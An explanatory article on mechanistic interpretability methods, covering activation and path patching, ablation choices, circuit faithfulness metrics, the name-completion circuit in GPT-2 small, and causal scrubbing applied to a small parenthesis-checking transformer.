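# Finding and testing circuits in neural networks: patching, causal scrubbing and dictionary features

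## Circuits, interventions and how they are scored

A circuit is the part of a neural network that carries out a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Training produces millions or billions of numerical weights but no explanation of what any of them does. Researchers can record every intermediate number while the network runs, change any of those numbers, and run it again to see how the output changes. Most circuit experiments work this way, and most use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

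### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. It first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction. Adding 1 to every logit would leave the prediction unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

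Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers both take their input from it and add their output to it. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. For each position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and the keys at all earlier positions, then converts the results into weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix. Queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, and values determine its content. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing the vector there through a large set of neurons, each of which applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of the vector's entries.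 GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and many circuit experiments use, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer.

Each component only adds to the residual stream, so what was already there stays. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and that the heads within a layer contribute to that sum independently. For example, the input to a head in layer 9 is the embedding plus one term for each head and MLP layer below it. A researcher can replace a single term, such as the output of a head in layer 3, and leave the rest alone. This justifies drawing the model as a computational graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each component to every later one, however many layers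 lie between them, because the output of the first is a term in the input of the second.

This picture is slightly simplified because a normalisation step rescales the sum before each component receives it, so changing one term also slightly changes the scale of the others. Elhage and colleagues left that step out of their analysis. They also worked mostly with small models that had no MLP layers, partly because they had much less success in understanding MLP layers.

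Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph of a model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. They studied how GPT-2 small chooses the name that follows "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A proposed circuit is a claim about the model, and it can be wrong because it leaves out a component that contributes to the behaviour or includes one that doesn't. Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph, and a node can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron.

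### Observing and intervening

The easiest way to guess a component's role is to observe its activation, the numbers it outputs on a given input. The activation may rise whenever the text mentions a city, or a researcher may train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the city from the activation. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe how probes became popular with the first large pre-trained language models, but note that the studies lacked consistent baselines and often did not verify their claims causally. A property can be present in an activation without affecting the output. The component may also track something else that tends to occur alongside the property.

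The remedy is to intervene. In the notation of Mueller and colleagues, let m be some measure of the output on input x, and let z be a component's activation, with natural value z₁. The researcher forces z to another value z₂ and computes the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here "do" marks a value the experimenter has imposed. A large effect shows that the component mattered for this input and this substitute value. A small effect is only weak evidence that the component didn't matter, because another component may have compensated for the change. The result also depends heavily on where z₂ comes from.

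### Activation patching

In activation patching, z₂ comes from a run of the same model on a different prompt. The experimenter writes a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ in the one respect that changes the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt, with the answer "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one, with the answer "Rome". The procedure takes three runs:

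1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value.

If the third run's output moves towards "Paris", the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experimenter then repeats the third run for each head or layer of interest.

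To say how far the output moved, researchers usually take the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and put it on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 in the patched run. The score is (2 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 3/5 = 0.6, so the patch has closed 60% of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can rise above 1, or fall below 0 if the patch pushes the output further towards "Rome". The scores of different components need not add up to 1, because an early head and a later head that depends on it can each get credit for the same information.

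Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures. Components add to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of it, so a component's contribution changes them by a roughly fixed amount. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The subtraction also cancels the effect of components that raise both city names equally. However, the model strongly favours the wrong answer on the corrupted prompt, so a patch that simply damages the model will lower that answer's logit and look like a partial restoration. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

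Patching only reveals the parts of a computation that differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt finds components that deal with the language and may miss the factual recall entirely, because that part of the computation could be the same in both runs.

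The direction of the patch also matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which component C works only if both A and B supply the right signal. Restoring A or B alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so denoising one component at a time finds only C, while noising finds all three. If C needs only A or B, denoising is the better search, because corrupting one has no effect while the other still works. Real models contain both arrangements. Some have backup heads, which take over when the experimenter disables the head that normally does the job.

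Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching changes only what passes along chosen edges, so a researcher can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

### Removing a component

Ablation is a cruder test of how a model behaves without a component at all. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) requires the value that replaces the component's output to carry no information about the input. Many values meet that requirement, and they give different results.

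Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is simple, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, argues for it because only zero ablation removes both the average part of a head's output and the part that varies with the input. The usual objection, which Wang and colleagues make, is that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing the head can break them for reasons unrelated to the task. In experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zero ablation of the edges outside the circuit, 71–95% of the total, left circuits in models of 410 million parameters or more with under 0.4% accuracy. Mean ablation left accuracies of 14–68% across the models tested.

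Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so a head's output can still indicate that the next word is a name, but not which name. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over their ordinary test sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. An average can also be a value that no actual prompt produces.

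Resampling ablation, also called noising, avoids that last problem by replacing the component's activation with its activation on another input, usually a random or corrupted one. The model computes each substituted activation on a real input, so the network stays closer to its normal range. But the substitute also carries information from the other input. An activation from a sentence about Alice may push the output towards "Alice", and the measured drop then reflects both the loss of the right signal and the addition of a wrong one.

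None of these ablation methods is correct in general. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show why with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because a compiler had written it into the weights. The model reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Whether tracking position is part of the task is up to the researcher, who decides it by choosing an ablation, knowingly or not.

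### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit C, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare what remains with the full model M. Faithfulness is how closely the two agree. Wang and colleagues write F for the average logit difference and measure |F(M) − F(C)|. The full model scored 3.56 on their sentences and the circuit fell short by 0.46, which means that it kept 87% of the original. A common alternative has the same form as the patching score:

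faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the score with every component ablated.

The figure depends on all the choices above. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) applied the normalised formula to the same circuit and got 0.956 with mean ablation but 0.644 with resampling. Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges instead of whole nodes could raise the median score well above 100%. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) respond to this dependence by reporting six diagnostics for each circuit instead of one number.

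F is also an average, so it barely reflects whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, because GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of these prompts. When Zhang and colleagues looked at the mistakes separately, under mean ablation, the circuit reproduced only 15.2% of them. Since there are only two candidate names, it gave the right answer on the other 84.8%. The circuit therefore does the task well but is a poor account of why the model fails.

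Faithfulness can also miss redundancy. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. Their completeness criterion catches this by removing the same components from the circuit C and the model M. The gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of it, the circuit is left empty and fails, while the full model still succeeds through C₂. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so researchers test only a sample, and a circuit that passes may still fail on an untested subset.

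Minimality is the opposite check, that every node in a circuit is needed. For each node v in C, there should be some set K of other nodes such that removing v after K makes a large difference, measured by |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|. Removing K first is necessary because of redundancy. In a circuit that includes both C₁ and C₂, removing one node of C₁ changes nothing because C₂ compensates, but the same node becomes indispensable once C₂ is removed. These criteria test whether the right components are in the circuit, but not whether a researcher is right about what each component computes. Causal scrubbing, a stricter procedure, tests that explanation by making every activation swap it implies should be harmless.

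### The choice of unit

So far the nodes have been heads, MLP layers and neurons, because the architecture supplies those parts, but they may be the wrong ones to use. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space, and that direction need not line up with any single neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, meaning that a single one responds to several unrelated features. If a neuron responds to both French cities and legal vocabulary, patching it changes both at once, and a circuit that includes it for the cities also brings in the legal vocabulary. Directions that each stand for one feature would make cleaner nodes, but researchers can't check every direction as they can every neuron, because there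 are infinitely many. Finding the useful ones takes an extra tool such as a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features. A circuit drawn only in those features leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

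## Finding the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small by patching

Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads as their nodes to trace how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification, because "Mary", who receives the drink, is the indirect object and "John" is the subject. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues set out to find which heads carry out each step.

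The test sentences come from 15 templates, each filled with two of 100 first names and with places and objects from a short list. Every filler is a single token, so the positions line up across sentences from the same template. Half of the sentences reverse the order of the first two names, so the model can't succeed by always picking the first one. The score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". It averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The corrupted prompts keep the template but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer.

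### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell whether a head acts on the answer directly or through other heads. It has a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver, which is either the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of some later heads. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and store the activations from both runs.
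2. Run the original sentence again. Replace the sender's output with its stored value from the three-name sentence, and freeze every other head at its stored value from the original sentence. Let the MLP layers and the normalisation steps recompute.
3. During this run, record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the receiver with the recorded value. Let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

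Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" effect here is one that passes through no other attention head. Wang and colleagues averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 sentence pairs. A large fall means the direct routes from sender to receiver carry information the model needs for the task.

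### From the answer back to the repeated name

The search began at the output, with each head in turn as the sender and the final residual stream as the receiver. Only a few late heads had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head, counting from 0) sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

The first three are the name mover heads. At the final token, "to", their attention to "Mary" averages 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more their output raises its logit. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by each head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

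Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Since a head's query helps determine where it attends, they made the name movers' queries the receiver. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. These heads attend from "to" to the second "John", and patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". They named them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject, because they suppress attention to the subject's name.

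The S-inhibition heads could do this by passing on the name itself ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid that position"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Random names in the original positions left only the location informative, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the positions of "Mary" and the first "John" kept the name correct but reversed the location, and the logit difference dropped to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Over all six combinations, a simple sum fits well:

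logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the location is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the wrong one. The location therefore affects the score more than twice as much as the name does. The location is probably relative, since adding text before the sentence left the score almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56).

The S-inhibition heads barely attend to the first "John", so they must get its location from other heads. Path patching into their values identified two pairs of heads that act at the second "John". One pair, the duplicate token heads, attends to the first "John". The other pair, the induction heads, attends to the next token, "went", where previous token heads have already stored information about which word came before. Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads as continuing repeated text by raising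 the score for B after "A B ... A", but in this circuit their output mainly indicates the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues altered only the position information in the output of these two pairs, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

A few weaker heads turned up when they made the keys of the S-inhibition heads the receiver. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads:

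| Class | Heads | Acts at → attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | Marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | Signals the repeat and its location |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | Supplies the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
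| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" → names, in varying proportions | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

This list omits the MLP layers because Wang and colleagues left them active throughout. Removing any one except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The model therefore needs these layers, and the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

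### Backup and negative heads

Several classes contain heads that do nearly the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated all three known name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found other heads that now wrote the answer. They kept the eight strongest that belonged to no other class, using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of these behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

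The two negative heads are copying heads with the sign reversed, so they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. After the ablation they also changed: they opposed the answer less, and head 10.7 slightly helped it. It is unclear why a model would have such heads, but Wang and colleagues speculate that hedging reduces the penalty for a confident mistake. They suggest that the backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

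*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of the compensation. Its experiment replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using activations from the three-name sentences. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with the gap shrinking to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. On this account, the negative heads suppress a name because earlier heads have already written it. Without the name movers, they have no particular name to suppress, so part of the lost logit difference comes back without any head having to detect the damage.

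A recent preprint by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extends this explanation to compensation in general. Instead of deleting a component, they vary the strength λ of the signal it carries, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measure the contribution E of a later component:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Suppose own is 0 and γ is −1. The later component then lowers the score by 1 in the intact model and contributes nothing once the signal is gone. In an ablation, this change would appear as an improvement of 1 and look like a repair, although the component only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed this law, all with a negative slope. Three didn't, and most of the evidence comes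 from a true-or-false task in four larger models, so it is too early to say that every backup head works this way.

### AND gates, OR gates and the direction of the patch

Backup heads cause trouble for patching because they resemble one input of an OR gate, where the direction of the patch decides what it finds. Suppose that A and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that a later component computes A AND B or A OR B. Patching A alone then gives:

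| Gate | Clean A into corrupted run (A = 1, B = 0) | Corrupted A into clean run (A = 0, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0: nothing restored, A looks irrelevant | 0: behaviour broken, A looks necessary |
| OR | 1: behaviour restored, A looks sufficient | 1: nothing broken, A looks irrelevant |

Heimersheim and Nanda associate AND gates with components that depend on one another in series and OR gates with redundant components in parallel. In the name-completion circuit, an induction head works like an AND gate because it needs the name at the current position to match the mark that a previous token head left at "went". Restoring the mark "follows John" in a run where the later name is Carol doesn't produce a match, but corrupting the mark in a clean run breaks one. The name movers and their backups behave more like an OR gate, since either group can produce the answer. Path patching and ablation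 both remove information from a clean run, so they tend to make redundant components look less important than they are.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) states the general result that patching corrupted activations into a clean run recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates. The reverse holds for patching clean activations into a corrupted run, and either direction recovers gates that add their inputs. Patching in both directions is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may still miss backup heads. The OR gate above assumes that B carries the answer on the clean prompt, whereas a backup head does little there, so restoring its clean activation has little effect. Wang and colleagues found the backups only after disabling the name movers and searching again. Compensation is usually partial, so some of an ablation's effect remains visible. In one study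 that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components compensated for about 70% of the effect, leaving 30%.

### How the circuit did on its own tests

A node in this circuit is a head at a particular token position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Its faithfulness of 87% is an average over prompts. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts individually, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Sentences with "John" before "Mary" scored higher than sentences with "Mary" first.

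In the completeness test, removing random sets of heads or whole classes, such as the name movers, left only small gaps between the circuit and the full model. Wang and colleagues then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the gap as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the model has other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The sets that produced the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes (one was 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9), which made it hard to tell what the circuit was missing.

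In the minimality test, removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value once a suitable set of other heads had been removed. Some heads had a much larger effect. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing the backup head 9.0 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41, even with all the name movers and negative heads removed.

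A comparison with a smaller circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Wang and colleagues built one from 13 heads, leaving out the backup and negative heads and the weaker duplicate token and induction heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. Part of the reason may be that the smaller circuit lacks the negative heads, since leaving out heads that lower the score can offset leaving out heads that raise it. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. The smaller circuit did worse than the larger one when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, as expected without the backups. Both circuits did about equally badly when they removed the deliberately chosen sets.

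Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the two names were introduced and before John hands something over. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. This supports the duplicate-detection part of the explanation, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

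### Varying the corruption and the metric

Wang and colleagues made one set of choices about corruption and measurement. Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter by searching for the same heads with ordinary activation patching, one head at a time, from clean into corrupted runs. They compared two ways of corrupting a name: replacing it with another name, or adding random (Gaussian) noise to its embedding. They also compared three metrics: the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole set of output probabilities is from that of the clean run. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect. In one experiment they corrupted the second "John", and in another they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John". Each cell below lists the heads that helped the answer,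 then those that hurt it:

| Corruption, metric | Second "John" corrupted | "Mary" and first "John" corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Name, logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; hurt: 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; hurt: 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name, probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; hurt: 10.7 | 9.9; hurt: none |
| Name, KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; hurt: 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; hurt: none |
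| Noise, logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; hurt: 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; hurt: 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6; hurt: 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; hurt: none |
| Noise, KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6; hurt: 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; hurt: none |

Every detected head belongs to the published circuit, which is somewhat reassuring. But no variant found more than eight of the circuit's 26 heads, and none found a previous token head or a backup head. Zhang and Nanda conclude that a full search needs path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

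The choice of which name to corrupt affected the results most, and each choice revealed only part of the mechanism. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which name is repeated, and patching then finds S-inhibition heads but misses two of the three name movers. Replacing the first two names changes which names are available to copy, and patching then finds the name movers but no S-inhibition heads.

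Noise creates a different problem by giving the model embeddings it never encountered in training. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they split it between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21), a pattern that doesn't occur when the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after a name replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean result), but only 0.49 of it after noise. Two of the noise experiments also made head 0.10 look harmful, although it is a duplicate token head that helps with the task.

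Measuring probability can miss negative heads because, with the second "John" replaced, the right answer has a probability of only 0.03, and no patch can lower it by more than that. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the detection threshold of 0.027, although the head was easy to detect using the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing names rather than adding noise, using the logit difference, and corrupting different tokens in turn.

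Later work has qualified the original finding mainly by showing how much the circuit's size and score depend on the test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that three heads suffice in GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.9 on its own measure, and that two suffice in each of five models with the same architecture but different random seeds. Other researchers have tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, reworded its prompts and looked for dictionary features that perform the same function as its heads.

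## Causal scrubbing on a parenthesis checker

Causal scrubbing tests claims about what each part of a circuit does, as well as which parts belong to it. The faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores for the name-completion circuit don't test those claims, and would have been the same if Wang and colleagues had described its S-inhibition heads as adjective detectors. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. One of their two test cases was a tiny transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced.

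Causal scrubbing relies on the fact that any explanation of a component implies that some inputs are interchangeable for it. If a head only detects whether a string has as many opening as closing parentheses, then swapping its activation on one string that passes this check for its activation on another that passes should not affect the model's performance. The method makes random swaps of this kind throughout the model at once and measures how much of the performance remains.

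### The three parts of a hypothesis

The behaviour to explain is an average over a dataset, usually the model's loss. On a yes-or-no task, the loss for one input is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. A hypothesis about the behaviour is a triple (G, I, c):

- G is the model's computational graph. Researchers may redraw it, for example by merging many minor terms into one node, provided it still gives the same output on every input.
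- I is the interpretation, a second graph whose nodes compute features a person can understand, such as "the two counts are equal".
- c maps each node of I to its own node in G. Wherever I has an edge, G must have an edge between the corresponding nodes.

The map c pairs up the nodes but doesn't specify how an activation encodes a feature. The test therefore checks only the weaker claim that when two inputs give a node of I the same value, their activations at the matching node of G should be interchangeable. Any part of G that c leaves out counts as unimportant, so its activation may come from any input.

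Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is above 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D checks whether at least one of the two numbers passed. A fourth node, C, also feeds into D but is unimportant. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first. A should also ignore the second and third numbers, so the values it receives for them can come from any input.

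### The algorithm

In an ordinary network, one component sends the same activation to many others. Testing each route separately requires a "treeified" model, which has a separate copy of the input and of every component along the way for each path from input to output. The tree gives the same output as the original when every copy receives the same input, but its branches can also be run on different texts. Swapping an activation is then the same as changing the inputs to everything upstream of it.

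In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the team's online account of the method, the algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and start at the output node of I.
2. Find the matching node in G and list its parents, the nodes that feed into it.
3. For each important parent (one that I includes), draw a new input from those that agree with the current reference on that parent's feature. Make this the reference for that parent, and repeat from step 2 there.
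4. For all the unimportant parents of the node, draw a single input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
5. When a branch reaches the input node, return the current reference.
6. Compute each node from the activations its parents returned, until the output node has a value. Average this value over many reference inputs.

In the toy model, suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7), for which D's feature is true. The algorithm might replace it at D with (1, 9, 2), for which D's feature is true only because of the second number. A's new input then has to match (1, 9, 2) on A's feature, not the original reference, so its first number must be 3 or less, as in (2, 2, 8). B's new input needs a second number above 3, as in (0, 5, 1). D now receives activations from two unrelated inputs, and A's feature is false, although it was true for the original reference. If the hypothesis is right,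 the output should be about as good as before.

These draws preserve the data distribution. If 26% of the reference strings are balanced, and the algorithm replaces each with a random string of the same kind, then 26% of the replacements are balanced too, and each string is as likely to appear as before. The same argument applies at every step, so each node of I receives the same combinations of parent values as in a normal run. Chan and colleagues prove that, under this constraint, the inputs at the ends of the tree have maximum entropy, meaning they are as random as they can be. Causal scrubbing therefore removes every correlation that the hypothesis doesn't require.

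The swaps at unimportant nodes are resampling ablations. Chan and colleagues prefer them to zero and mean ablation because calling a component unimportant means that its activation carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the model would work equally well without it. They imagine a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but, because it was trained with dropout, falls back on M3 when M2 is off. Zeroing M2 triggers the fallback, so M2 looks irrelevant. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input lowers performance, which shows that the model was using M2.

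Causal scrubbing is awkward to apply to continuous quantities because it swaps two inputs only if they agree exactly on a feature. If a hypothesis depends on a specific combination, such as one name at three particular positions in a text, the dataset may contain no second example to swap in. The algorithm also visits a node once for every path from it to the output, and a member of the team confirmed in a comment under Redwood Research's post that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

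*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Like causal scrubbing, causal abstraction tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs. The main difference is that it includes swaps that should change the answer and checks whether the answer changes as predicted, while causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave performance intact.

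### How the model checks parentheses

The parenthesis checker has three layers with two attention heads each. Unlike GPT-2's heads, these can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The input is a start marker at position 0 followed by up to 40 parentheses, and a classifier takes the answer from position 0. Chan and colleagues used only randomly generated strings, on which the model is right 99.99% of the time and has a loss of 0.0003. The training data also contained deliberately tricky strings, which the model handles less well and the explanation doesn't cover.

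From earlier work on the model, they believed that it reads the string from right to left and tracks the share of opening parentheses. Let pᵢ be that share in the part of the string from position i to the end. The model then needs two tests:

- The equal-count test checks that the whole string has as many opening as closing parentheses, so p₁ = 0.5.
- The nesting-depth test checks that pᵢ is at most 0.5 at every position. A higher share means that some opening parenthesis has no closing one after it to match.

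A string is balanced if it passes both. These four short strings show how the tests come apart:

| String | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Equal count | Nesting depth | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| `()))` | 1/4, 0, 0, 0 | Fail | Pass | No |
| `())(` | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | Pass | Fail | No |
| `)(()` | 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 0 | Pass | Fail | No |

Head 0.0 computes the shares. At each position it spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones, so its output is an average of what it writes for an opening parenthesis (h_open) and for a closing one (h_close). These two vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions, which gives:

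output = p × h_open + (1 − p) × h_close ≈ (2p − 1) × (h_open − h_close) / 2

The output therefore moves along a single line as p goes from 0 to 1. The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn the shares into pass-or-fail results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the equal-count result from position 1, where the share covers the whole string, to position 0. Head 2.1 gathers the nesting-depth results from all positions and signals that the string is unbalanced if any position fails.

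### One string through experiment 1a

The first experiment tested only the last step of this account. In the hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 output the result of the equal-count test, head 2.1 outputs the result of the nesting-depth test, and the model outputs "balanced" if both tests pass. G has one node for each of these three heads' direct contribution to the final residual stream at position 0, and one node for everything else added there, including the output of the MLP layers and the other heads.

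Suppose the reference input is `(())`, which passes both tests. The algorithm draws four more strings, which might be:

- `())(` for head 1.0, which needs a string that passes the equal-count test
- `)(()` for head 2.0, which needs another such string, drawn separately
- `()))` for head 2.1, which needs a string that passes the nesting-depth test
- `))((` for everything else, which can be any string

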